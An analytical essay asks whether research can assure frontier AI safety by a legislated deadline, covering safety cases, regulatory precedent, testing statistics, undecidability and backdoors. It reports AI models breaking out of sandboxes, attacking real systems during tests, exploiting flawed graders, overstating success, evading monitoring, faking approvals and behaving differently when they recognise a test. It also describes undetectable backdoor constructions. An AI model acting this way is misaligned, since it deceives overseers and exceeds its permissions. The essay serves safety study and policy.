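# Is There a Credible Research Path to Assuring the Safety of Frontier AI?

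## What assurance means and what makes a research path credible

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single model can write software, answer medical questions, operate a computer and hold a conversation. A handful of companies build such models. Some of the harms people fear from them are very large, such as help with biological weapons or systems that escape their developers' control. Some have therefore proposed requiring developers to show, by a set date, that their most capable models are safe. If no line of research could make this possible in time, the requirement would amount to either a ban on these models or a formality.

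Developers make a frontier model in two stages. In pretraining, they feed an enormous body of text to a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values (its parameters), and a training program repeatedly adjusts those values so that the network gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes, for example, a network of one trillion parameters that its developer trained on web text with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the network answers questions or carries out tasks, people or automatic graders score the results, and the program shifts the parameters towards whatever scored well. Engineers write the training program, pick the data and decide what to score, but they don't write down what the model will do. Its behaviour comes from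 parameter values that nobody set by hand and nobody can read the way a programmer reads source code. A reviewer therefore can't trace a given action to a line of code, as they could with ordinary software.

### Assurance

Assurance means justified, independently checkable confidence that a system will not cause a specified harm in a specified setting. People often confuse it with good test results, compliance with the developer's own policy, or a low estimate of risk, all of which are easier for a developer to provide.

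A model that passes its tests has behaved well on the inputs that somebody thought to try, and any wider conclusion needs a further argument about the tests themselves. According to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), when a red team, a group engaged by a developer to break a system's safeguards, finds nothing, that is evidence of safety only to the extent that there are positive reasons to think the team capable and well motivated. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a developer must show to conclude from a model's failure on a test that the model could not help anyone build a weapon. The developer must show that the harmless stand-in task tracks the dangerous one; that the model fails even after fine-tuning, which is extra training on worked examples of the task; that fine-tuning of this kind brings out whatever ability is there; that the model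 will not pick up the ability after release; and that the testers are roughly as inventive as the people who would misuse it. Only the second of these five claims is a test result. Clymer and colleagues judged the assumptions behind the third, that fine-tuning reliably brings out hidden ability, to be poorly understood.

Several frontier developers have published safety frameworks, company-wide policies that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and list the safeguards required when a model crosses one. Complying with a framework is different from assuring safety, because a developer could follow its framework fully without showing that the thresholds are in the right place. Buhl and colleagues say that a developer who wants to turn compliance into assurance has to argue separately that following the framework is enough to avoid unacceptable risk. The developers know that this argument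 is missing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states in a policy document that it cannot yet give highly specific detail on which evaluations or safeguards safety will require, so its recommendations to the industry focus on analysis and argument.

A developer or a panel of forecasters may sincerely put the chance of disaster at one in ten thousand, and may be right. Assurance adds the reasoning that would let someone with a different starting view check that figure. An estimate that rests on the forecaster's judgment will not persuade such a person, and AISI notes that researchers disagree strongly both about how likely severe harm is and about whether particular safety methods work.

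### The safety case

Engineers in other industries already set out this kind of reasoning in safety cases. The British defence standard that AISI adopts defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. According to Buhl and colleagues, the practice developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assurance had traditionally meant following design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following rules gave companies no reason to examine the safety of the whole system. Developers in nuclear power and aviation now write safety cases too. Usually the developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or a regulator then decides whether the system may run. All three presume that the system is unsafe until somebody shows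 otherwise.

In an invented example, a nuclear plant operator's top claim is that a grid failure will leave the cooling pumps without power less than once in 100,000 years. Three sub-claims support this claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The grid fails for long enough to matter at most once in ten years | The grid company's outage records |
| Each of the two backup generators starts at least 99 times in 100 | The log of monthly start tests |
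| Nothing can stop both generators at once | Separate buildings and fuel tanks; a flood survey |

Multiplying one tenth by one hundredth by one hundredth gives one in 100,000 per year. That result depends almost entirely on the last row. If a single flood can drown both generators, the true figure is close to the chance of such a flood during an outage, and years of perfect start tests would not have revealed the problem. A reviewer who can see the argument laid out knows to check the flood survey.

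Buhl and colleagues sketch how the same format might apply to a frontier model. The objective is to keep the probability that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model lacks the capabilities needed to cause such an event, and the evidence includes evaluation results, reports from outside red teams and a forecast of how much the model could improve after release. The scope includes a margin for one year of improvement in prompting and surrounding software. Once users exceed that margin, the case lapses and the developer must write another. The sketch illustrates the structure of a case, and Buhl and colleagues do not claim that it would be sound even for the models of 2024. Some critics think the format gives false comfort, but a developer who uses it must state what would have to be true for the system to be safe.

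### Four routes

Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument a developer could use to support the top claim. They explain them with an analogy in which a robber stands for the AI system and stealing a diamond stands for the catastrophe. One can argue that the robber is an infant who cannot yet walk (inability), that he is in jail (control), or that he is firmly committed to obeying the law (trustworthiness). One can also hire a security firm and take its manager's word that the diamond is safe (deference). The manager stands for a second AI system whose judgment people have reason to trust. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through these arguments in this order as models improved.

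Inability is the easiest of these to argue, but the argument is ceasing to hold as models become more capable. Clymer and colleagues rated tests for dangerous capabilities highly on practicality and strength of evidence, but poorly on how far they extend to more powerful systems, since a model that could do half of a large economy's mental work would almost certainly have some dangerous abilities. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), Sam Bowman discussed Anthropic's first attempt at a safety case against sabotage by its own model. He found that the models of the time were already close to the point where this argument fails, because without monitoring they could "do a lot of quite scary things". Deference needs an AI adviser that somebody has already shown to be trustworthy, so it cannot come first.

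That leaves four lines of research as candidates.

- **Auditing a model's internals.** Researchers examine the computations inside the network for signs of deception or hidden aims, mostly in order to establish what Clymer and colleagues call trustworthiness.
- **Formal verification.** Researchers prove mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated property, which could in principle support an argument of any of the kinds above.
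- **Control arguments.** The developer assumes the worst about the model's intentions and shows that monitoring and restrictions would still stop it from causing unacceptable harm.
- **Alignment safety cases.** The developer argues that the model would not cause the harm even if it could, because its aims and conduct are what the developer intended.

A set of sketches that Anthropic published in 2024 covers much of the same ground. They concern a hypothetical model whose developer cannot rule out that it could cause a catastrophe or undermine the tests meant to detect this ability. One sketch relies on reading the model's internals, another on control, and the third on an analysis of incentives, in which the developer asks whether anything in training could have rewarded sabotage. The third belongs with the alignment safety cases. None of the sketches uses formal verification, and their author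 thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible. Advocates of formal proof consider it necessary for sufficient safety, so AISI lists its practicality among the field's open disagreements.

None of these routes was ready in 2024. Clymer and colleagues listed sixteen arguments and gave none of them full marks on all three of practicality, strength and reach. None of Anthropic's sketches fully dealt with the risk of sabotage, in their author's judgment. But a legislator considering a deadline some years away needs to know whether a route that does not work today could reasonably be expected to work by then.

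### When a path is credible

American environmental regulators have had to answer that kind of question since 1970, when Congress amended the Clean Air Act to set emission limits that no existing technology could meet and left industry to find the means. Economists call this technology-forcing regulation, and Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, describes the Act as probably its most famous American example. Regulators can force new technology only if they may require more than existing technology can achieve, but with no limit on what they may require, they could demand the impossible.

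The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, distinguished the two in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U. S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1981), a dispute over diesel soot. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had set a limit of 0.20 grams of particulates per mile for 1985 cars. It was relying on the trap-oxidizer, a filter that catches soot and periodically burns it off. No version of the device was good enough yet. The law required 50,000 miles of durability, and the best result reported to the agency was 12,800 miles, from a metal-mesh trap that collected about 55 per cent of the soot on a gentle test cycle without hills. General Motors argued that any standard was premature because nobody could say when a working system would arrive until somebody solved the outstanding problems.

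The court sided with the agency. It accepted that a forecast of invention can never be as certain as a mathematical deduction. It required the agency to answer any theoretical objections to the method, identify the major steps that remained, and give "plausible reasons for believing" that the industry could finish every one of them before the deadline. The EPA had identified the remaining steps as a durable filter material, a way of burning off the soot, and a mechanism to start the burning automatically. Its reasons for optimism were the marked progress of the previous eighteen months, the range of materials that had filtered well when new, and the manufacturers' own projections that 1985 was possible. The court found this sufficient and did not require the agency to rebut speculation that some unspecified factor might get in the way.

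Applied to AI, the ruling gives a usable definition of a credible research path. A path is credible if every objection of principle to it has been answered, its supporters can name the steps that remain, and there are plausible reasons to expect each step within the lead time, the period between setting a requirement and the date when developers must meet it. This test for setting a requirement is much easier to pass than the requirement itself, and a path that passes it can still fail. The court was tolerant partly because production was years away, so the EPA could still relax the standard if the research disappointed. The same court had earlier been far stricter when the deadline was close.

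The catalytic converter illustrates this test. It passes hot exhaust over a material that turns pollutants into harmless gases, and around 1970 nobody had a serious objection to it in principle. *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979) recounts that firms were already selling converters for non-automotive uses in the 1950s, and that by 1957 the car industry's own researchers had judged an oxidizing catalyst the most promising way to remove hydrocarbons. They had also identified the obstacles, including size, heat, slow warm-up and above all the lead in petrol, which poisons the catalyst. But there was little evidence that converters could perform as required. According to the record before the D.C. Circuit in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), only one of about 500 test vehicles had met the 1975 limits, and none had covered the required 50,000 miles. The National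 Academy of Sciences reported that the technology was "not available at this time", but thought that the larger manufacturers could possibly succeed if, among other things, they could replace worn catalysts and drivers could buy fuel with very little lead in it. The government could act on fuel itself, and the EPA banned leaded petrol from cars with converters and required wide sale of an unleaded grade, under rules described in the *Amoco v. EPA* opinion on Justia. Most new cars sold in the United States for 1975 had converters, but they met interim limits rather than the original ones. The court had overturned the EPA's refusal to delay the original limits because the agency had not shown that its method of prediction was reliable, and the EPA had then substituted the interim limits.

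I see two places where the analogy is weak, and both make the test harder for AI. The first is measurement. The limits for cars came with a test procedure and a number in grams per mile. Congress left a particulate limit out of the 1970 Act because, as the D.C. Circuit recalled, nobody yet had a technique for measuring particulates from vehicles. For several of the AI routes, researchers still have to find out what to measure. The second is the kind of work that remains. The EPA could say that the trap-oxidizer's problems were engineering problems, and that solving them depended more on resources than on any scientific breakthrough. AISI says the methods for very capable AI systems rest on open questions that may be scientific as well as engineering ones.

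Clymer and colleagues draw much the same distinction when they rate safety arguments for practicality. An argument is strong if a frontier company could do the remaining work within a year, moderate if it needs research of a kind that has been making incremental progress, and weak if it needs breakthroughs of a kind the field has not yet seen. It is hard to imagine a plausible reason to expect such a breakthrough by a given date. They rated control arguments moderate to strong, but thought that the most ambitious arguments for trustworthiness, such as showing that a model is not merely pretending to be aligned, would probably need fundamental advances.

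Whether a research path is credible also depends on the claim it is meant to support. The catalytic converters of 1975 dealt with hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide but not with nitrogen oxides, the third pollutant Congress had singled out in car exhaust. A "three-way" converter that handles all three works efficiently only when the engine keeps the ratio of air to fuel close to 14.5 to 1, so it needed an oxygen sensor and tight control of the fuel supply. Dexter reports that in early 1975 a General Motors vice president was still calling it "a theoretical possibility". Volvo had it on sale in California late the next year. In 1970, the right answer to whether catalysts would clean up car exhaust by 1975 was therefore yes for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, at somewhat looser limits than Congress wanted, and no for nitrogen oxides.

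Claims about AI differ in strength in the same way, and by much more. "This model, used inside one company under constant monitoring, will not copy itself to an outside server in the next six months" is a weak claim. "This model, open to anyone, will not cause a catastrophe by any means" is a very strong one, and research that could support the weak claim by a given date might still be far from supporting the strong one. The acceptable probability of catastrophe also varies widely. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 per cent over a period of deployment as an example, whereas Buhl and colleagues give one in ten million per year. For a one-year deployment, and setting aside their different definitions of catastrophe, the second figure is ten thousand times stricter. If a legislature requires only that developers show their models are safe, developers can choose between these figures.

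## How sure one would need to be, and why testing alone falls short

The figure a legislature picks determines how much testing a developer would need. A run here is one task or conversation, and a failure is any outcome the safety claim rules out. If a model fails in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If none of the n runs fails, statisticians call 3/n the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, n runs would turn up at least one failure more than 95 times in 100.

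After 3,000 clean runs, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as one in 1,000. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the tests don't establish that. A model that passed all 3,000 could still fail up to 10,000 times a day in a service that handles 10 million daily runs.

The result looks worse to someone who wants to predict the next runs. Suppose she starts with no opinion and treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. By Bayes' rule, after n clean runs, the probability that the next n will also be clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. So after 3,000 clean tests, there is about a 50% chance that the next 3,000 runs will be clean, and a system that does 10 million runs a day completes that many in 26 seconds. She could be more confident if she had other good reasons to expect a low failure rate, but then much of her assurance would come from those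 reasons.

The table applies the 3/n bound to stricter standards. The last two rows use example thresholds for AI catastrophe from Clymer and colleagues and from Buhl and colleagues.

| Claim | Clean record needed for 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 runs | 3,000 runs |
| Fewer than 1 failure in a billion hours (the civil aviation figure) | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |
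| Under 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe per deployment | 3,000 deployments |
| Under one in ten million chance of catastrophe per year | 30 million years of operation |

No developer can repeat a deployment 3,000 times, so the natural substitute is to count runs. A service with 10 million runs a day makes 3.65 billion a year. To keep the chance of a catastrophe in that year under 0.1 per cent, the chance per run must stay below about one in 3.65 trillion. Showing this by testing would take 11 trillion runs without a catastrophe, or 3,000 years of the service's traffic.

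Engineers met this problem long before frontier models existed. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined whether anyone could show that complex software was reliable enough for the most demanding uses. They were responding to a requirement that certain safety-critical systems have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour, as they recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They considered testing, models that extrapolate from a falling failure rate as engineers fix faults, calculations of a system's reliability from its structure, and informal appeals to good engineering practice. Combining this evidence raised the level of reliability that engineers could demonstrate, but not by enough, and they concluded that no solution existed at the time. Three years later, in *Rigorously Assessing Software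 Reliability and Safety*, Strigini and Fenton (1996) still judged it impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before the software went into operation.

Regulators approved such software anyway. The British Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, which depended on digital avionics to stay in the air, although the authority's own head of avionics, Brian Perry, admitted that it could not fully verify the aircraft's software. The paper *design for validation*, which proposes building systems so that engineers can rigorously validate them, treats the A320 as premature. A regulator can evidently keep a strict numerical requirement while accepting evidence too weak to show that it has been met, and the same could happen under an AI law that sets such a requirement.

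Unlike aircraft makers, AI developers can produce test runs in enormous numbers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) searched roughly 481 million transcripts of the company's models, mostly from tests and training. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. If all 481 million had been representative and free of failures, they would have bounded the failure rate at about one in 160 million. That is a far tighter bound than 3,000 tests can give, but a service with 10 million runs a day could still fail about once every 16 days.

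The search confirmed four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had found three of them earlier, among about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. If each incident counts as one transcript, a random check of 3,000 of these would have had about a 94% chance of missing all three. The fourth was in a batch that the earlier search had overlooked, so a developer can miscount its failures even when it is looking hard for them.

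The count of clean runs also starts again when the developer changes the model. If testers find a failure and engineers retrain the model to remove it, the earlier clean runs came from a model with different parameters. They are still some evidence about the new model, but how much depends on an argument that the retraining changed nothing else important. OpenAI accepts a version of this point. It warns in *How we measure alignment* that evidence that established confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

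### Whether the tests resemble real use

The 3/n bound assumes that the test runs are a random sample of future runs, which safety tests rarely are. People usually write the tests in advance, often as variations of one another, and 3,000 rewordings of one request may provide little more evidence than a single trial if the model responds to them all in the same way.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) gives recommendations drawn from the company's experience of designing, running and reporting safety tests. It acknowledges that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, the company means that the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built.

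Many of those tests consist of a single question, but people who want harmful help often work up to it over several messages. Business Standard describes one of the paper's examples, in which a user presents a romance scam as help for a recently widowed relative seeking a financially secure partner. Each question seems harmless, and only the whole conversation makes it clear that the user intends to target vulnerable people. Anthropic therefore has a second AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says, and the tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. Single questions and long conversations can also give different results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did slightly worse than Opus 5 on single requests, mainly those about illegal drugs. In longer conversations, it did better on biological weapons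 and worse on surveillance and influence operations.

A test can also measure the wrong thing. If it measures refusals, a model that refuses every question about suicide gets a perfect score, yet that model fails a person in crisis who needs to be directed to human help. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that, according to the company, results can shift depending on whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, and even on how the answer options are arranged. A model may also score well because the test questions leaked into its training data.

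At this scale, developers often use other AI models to judge the answers. According to Business Standard, Anthropic cautions that a judge may pass a harmful answer because it carries a warning, or favor answers just for being longer. If the judge detects only half of all failures, a clean record bounds the true failure rate at 6/n instead of 3/n. Developers can tolerate this if they know how much their judges miss, which is why Anthropic recommends checking them against human experts. A judge that tends to miss one particular kind of failure is a more serious problem, because more tests of the same sort will never reveal it.

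Some of the most informative tests are unrepresentative on purpose. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment that a model is supposed to stay inside. Most of the tasks could only be solved by breaking out. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of the scenarios, against 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. The 3.1 per cent is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5.2 breaks rules in ordinary work, where most tasks don't require it. That rate could well be lower, but to say how much lower, a developer would need to know how often real tasks put the model under similar pressure, which the scenarios don't measure.

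### Models that recognise a test

Better test design could reduce all of these faults. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to deal with because it tends to grow as models improve. According to OpenAI, more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent replies from simulated tools, made-up data, and obstacles that look planted. A test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next.

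Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, two versions of one underlying model that Anthropic released in November 2026, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic thinks this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Anthropic also uses tools that read a model's internal computations to look for awareness the model does not voice. In its automated behavioural audit, an AI judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. cheema reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that 43 per cent of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or more, the level at which the judge saw a link to a concrete choice or action. The share was 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per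 cent for Opus 5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, had already listed as a limitation of the company's assessment that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

As a rough illustration, suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and otherwise fails at a fixed rate. Only the tests it does not recognise then provide evidence about real use. If it recognises 43 per cent of 3,000 tests, the remaining 1,710 put an upper bound of about 1 in 570 on its real failure rate. If it recognises 99 per cent, only 30 informative tests remain and the bound rises to about 1 in 10. If it recognises all of them, the tests put no bound on its real failure rate.

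On these assumptions, today's levels of awareness would weaken the evidence without destroying it. But the calculation assumes that models recognise tests at random, and they probably don't. *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, clearly voiced suspicion of being tested mainly in the most extreme scenarios and in those designed to look like tests. Scenarios about catastrophe are extreme almost by definition, so a developer could have plenty of informative tests for everyday misconduct and almost none for the behaviour that matters most for a safety law.

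The extreme case is a model that behaves well only when tested. Suppose that, before testing, a reviewer puts the chance that a model is safe at 90 per cent, that it is openly faulty at 9 per cent, and that it misbehaves only outside tests at 1 per cent. A long run of clean tests rules out the openly faulty model. The other two would both pass every test, so the odds between them stay at 90 to 1 however many tests she runs. Because the openly faulty case has been eliminated, her estimate for the dangerous case rises slightly, to 1.1 per cent. If she needs it below one in ten million, behavioural tests will not be enough.

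Findings conflict on whether current models change their behaviour in tests, and in which direction. The clearest sign of better behaviour under test comes from a small experiment that its author calls very tentative. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a honeypot, which is a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 per cent to 7 per cent. With Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57 per cent against 53). Across a set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5. Yet when peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, it exploited the flaw, and overall it seemed to lie and overclaim about as much as Opus 5.5. Someone who looked only at the honeypots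 would have concluded that Anthropic had nearly solved the problem.

OpenAI's researchers found the opposite pattern. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often voiced a mistaken idea of the test's purpose. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true objective changed its success rate substantially, and telling it a false one changed the rate substantially in the opposite direction.

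The two results may be compatible, because the models were different and the line that peralice added mentioned what the benchmark measured, which made it closer to stating an objective than to just announcing a test. Either way, the OpenAI result does not show that tests err on the safe side. Hsu and Arnesen could measure the gap because agents meet warnings often enough in real use that someone can count how they respond. Catastrophic actions have no such real-world rate to compare with test results. And if a score depends partly on the model's guess about the test's purpose, it could shift in either direction when the next model guesses differently.

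The sandbox results give some reason to think that test awareness does not fully explain the recent improvement. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 had nearly the same awareness scores in Anthropic's audit (35 and 36 per cent), but Mythos 5.1 broke out of the sandbox in 21 per cent of scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent. Most of that difference presumably has another cause, though the audit and the sandbox used different scenarios, and a model may recognise tests more often in one than in the other.

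Ideally, a developer would show that the model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. cheema calls this evaluation invariance and objects that Anthropic reports how common awareness of being tested is without estimating how much, or in which direction, it changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The objection is fair, and a developer could run the missing experiment now. It would help with frequent misbehaviour, but for rare misbehaviour the developer would again need a very large number of runs, and would have to know that the model had taken them for real.

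The four break-ins show that a real setting can also be mistaken for a test. In each case the prompt described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. Claude attacked real systems in what everyone involved had labelled a test. Anthropic has since hardened its test environments and, as Ryan reports, temporarily stopped running many tests that give models internet access. These changes make testing safer, but they probably also make tests easier to tell from real work.

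### What behavioural tests can support

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, treats safety tests as scientific experiments and recommends asking what each one measured and which claims the measurement supports. Examined this way, behavioural tests support several useful claims.

Capability tests are good evidence that a model lacks an ability. The 3/n bound matters less here, because a model that doesn't know how to carry out a difficult laboratory procedure will fail at it nearly every time, and a few dozen varied attempts can make that clear. In the system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic argues along these lines that the model can't substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop novel biological or chemical weapons, since it still has several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in an earlier model. Named weaknesses are better evidence than a low score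 alone, because a reviewer can ask whether they would really stop a weapons project.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two premises that such arguments usually rely on. The first is that a model that does not show an ability in testing probably can't cause harm with it. The second is that evaluators will see weaker precursors before a dangerous ability arrives. Careless testing can easily make the first premise false. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* accuses OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of failing to bring out their models' full abilities in tests, and of mostly failing to explain why the results, which often look strong, indicate safety. Developers could fix both faults with more effort and fuller reporting. A model that deliberately underperforms would be a more serious problem, and Anthropic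 lists as a limitation that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes. Even when a model is not deliberately underperforming, a low success rate needs careful interpretation. If a model can write a working cyberattack once in 1,000 tries, an attacker who can easily check each try can run it 1,000 times.

Behavioural tests also catch common faults, and they need relatively few sessions to do so. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault at least once, a tester needs a number of sessions equal to about 3 divided by the fault's rate, so a fault that occurs in 2 per cent of sessions will probably show up within 150. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with AI programming assistants and found that the assistants severely overstated their success in about 2 per cent of them and severely evaded monitoring in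 a similar share. Agents had falsely claimed approval from reviewing agents and had added code to a project's main version without permission. With a sample of this size, the margin of error on a 2 per cent rate is about 0.3 percentage points either way, leaving aside errors in judging what counts as severe. Because the sessions came from actual use, Zhang did not have to argue that an artificial test resembled it, although rates could still differ for other users and tasks.

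Comparisons between models hold up fairly well too. OpenAI notes that in the study of agents and warnings, models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, even though the scores themselves were inaccurate. A developer can therefore use a flawed test to check whether a new model is worse than the last one, provided the flaw affects both to a similar degree. Evaluation awareness is rising from one model to the next, so developers need to check that condition each time.

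A single failure can also refute a claim that a model never misbehaves in a particular way. OpenAI gives AI agents large amounts of computing time to search for misbehaviour, and the agents alter the task after each attempt based on how the model responded. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. When such a search finds nothing, the 3/n bound does not apply, because the attempts are neither independent nor typical of real use. The value of an empty search depends on the searchers' skill, as AISI said of red teams. Developers can estimate that skill by checking how often the same agents find deliberately planted faults.

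## Whether strong assurance is impossible in principle

In the diesel case, the court expected the EPA to answer any theoretical objections to the trap-oxidizer before relying on it. Similar objections to AI assurance come from the theory of computation and from cryptography. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues more broadly that people cannot fully explain, predict or control advanced AI. If any of these objections succeeded outright, more lead time would not make strong assurance possible.

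### Undecidability

In the early 1950s, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. Behaviour here means what the program outputs for each input, and the theorem applies to any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as "never outputs instructions for making a nerve agent".

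For example, a program could check each even number above 2 and print the instructions if it ever finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Determining whether this program is safe would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742. A method that worked for every program would have to settle all questions of this kind, including whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved that no method can determine this for every program.

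Rice's theorem does not show that nobody can assure the safety of a frontier model. Critics argue that it does, because a frontier model is a program, assuring its safety means establishing a fact about its behaviour of the kind the theorem covers, and no algorithm can establish such facts for all programs. But as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out, the theorem excludes a method that decides for every function, and leaves open whether someone can decide for a particular one.

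A reviewer can also answer "not shown". No theorem rules out a checker that rejects every unsafe program and many safe ones too. Such a checker would reject the prime-hunting program, whose author would then have to write something easier to check. Safety cases already work this way, because they presume that a system is unsafe. Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether a checker this strict would ever approve a system as capable as a frontier model.

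In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary models. They recommend building AI systems from components and operations already proved to have the desired property. They also point out that a single pass through an ordinary neural network is a fixed amount of arithmetic, so it always finishes. In principle, someone could check every possible input, but in practice there are far too many. A 125-character message takes up 1,000 bits, which allows about 10³⁰¹ different messages.

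Melo and colleagues also suggest a less demanding approach, in which a judge program checks each output as the model produces it and substitutes a harmless one if the output fails. The guarantee is then only as good as the judge, and it is hard to write a judge that captures what people want. Agents add a further difficulty because they call the model repeatedly until they determine that the task is finished, which may never happen. Melo and colleagues would stop an agent after a fixed number of steps. This makes its safety decidable again, though not necessarily practical to decide, and it limits how long the agent can work.

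Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that the problem remains even for finite systems. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide in general whether a property holds in every finite structure, and an AI that rewrites its own code might become any of a vast range of systems. Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safe system will remain safe after it next modifies itself. He concludes that a lasting safety certificate is possible only for systems that have stopped changing in any way that affects their behaviour.

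He concedes that someone could verify one fixed system at one moment, although the computation may be impractically long. A regulator could therefore require a new safety case after every change, just as the safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues lapses once the model improves beyond the sketch's margin. This would not work for a system that rewrites itself without waiting for review. A regulator would have to forbid such rewriting or accept weaker evidence.

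Gumbau Mezquita also argues that AI supervisors only move the problem, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would be a general AI that needs auditing too. This is a serious objection to deference and to any scheme in which the supervisor must vouch for all of another system's future behaviour. A monitor in a control argument has an easier job, since it only has to approve or block one proposed action at a time.

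Undecidability therefore mainly affects formal verification. It rules out a checker that works for every system, and a permanent certificate for a system that can rewrite itself. It does not rule out a proof about a particular model that its developer designed to make such a proof possible.

### Hidden behaviour that no efficient test can find

The cryptographic objection concerns backdoors, which are hidden mechanisms that change a model's behaviour on inputs containing a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. The firm builds in a backdoor and keeps the key. It can then sell customers a service that alters a few details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model always approves the loan.

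Goldwasser and colleagues proved two results about such backdoors, both under the standard cryptographic assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any feasible computation. The first applies to any model, but only if the reviewer can do no more than submit inputs and read outputs. Such a reviewer cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The second result is stronger because it holds even if the reviewer has the complete network and its training data, but it covers only two particular training methods for simple networks. In those cases, no efficient method can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed method and data, and tampers only with the method's random numbers.

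*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the full-access result to networks with many layers. The backdoor lets the trainer find, for any input, a very different one that the network treats as almost the same, which could get forbidden material past a filter. Even a reviewer with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess whether a given network was backdoored. The theorem requires that the first layer consist of random numbers that training never changes, that the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and that the inputs be whole numbers within a fixed range. Frontier language models don't meet these conditions, because training adjusts their first layer along with the rest. Bogdanov and colleagues say that other researchers have used heavier cryptography to hide backdoors in a class of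 language models, but that the method is impractical and requires even models without a backdoor to contain scrambled circuits.

The argument against assurance is that a frontier model might contain hidden behaviour of this kind, that no efficient examination would reveal it, and that a reviewer who can't exclude it can't assure safety. Nobody has proved that efficient examination would fail for the networks frontier developers use. But given how far the theorems have advanced since 2022, it would be imprudent to rely on the lack of a proof.

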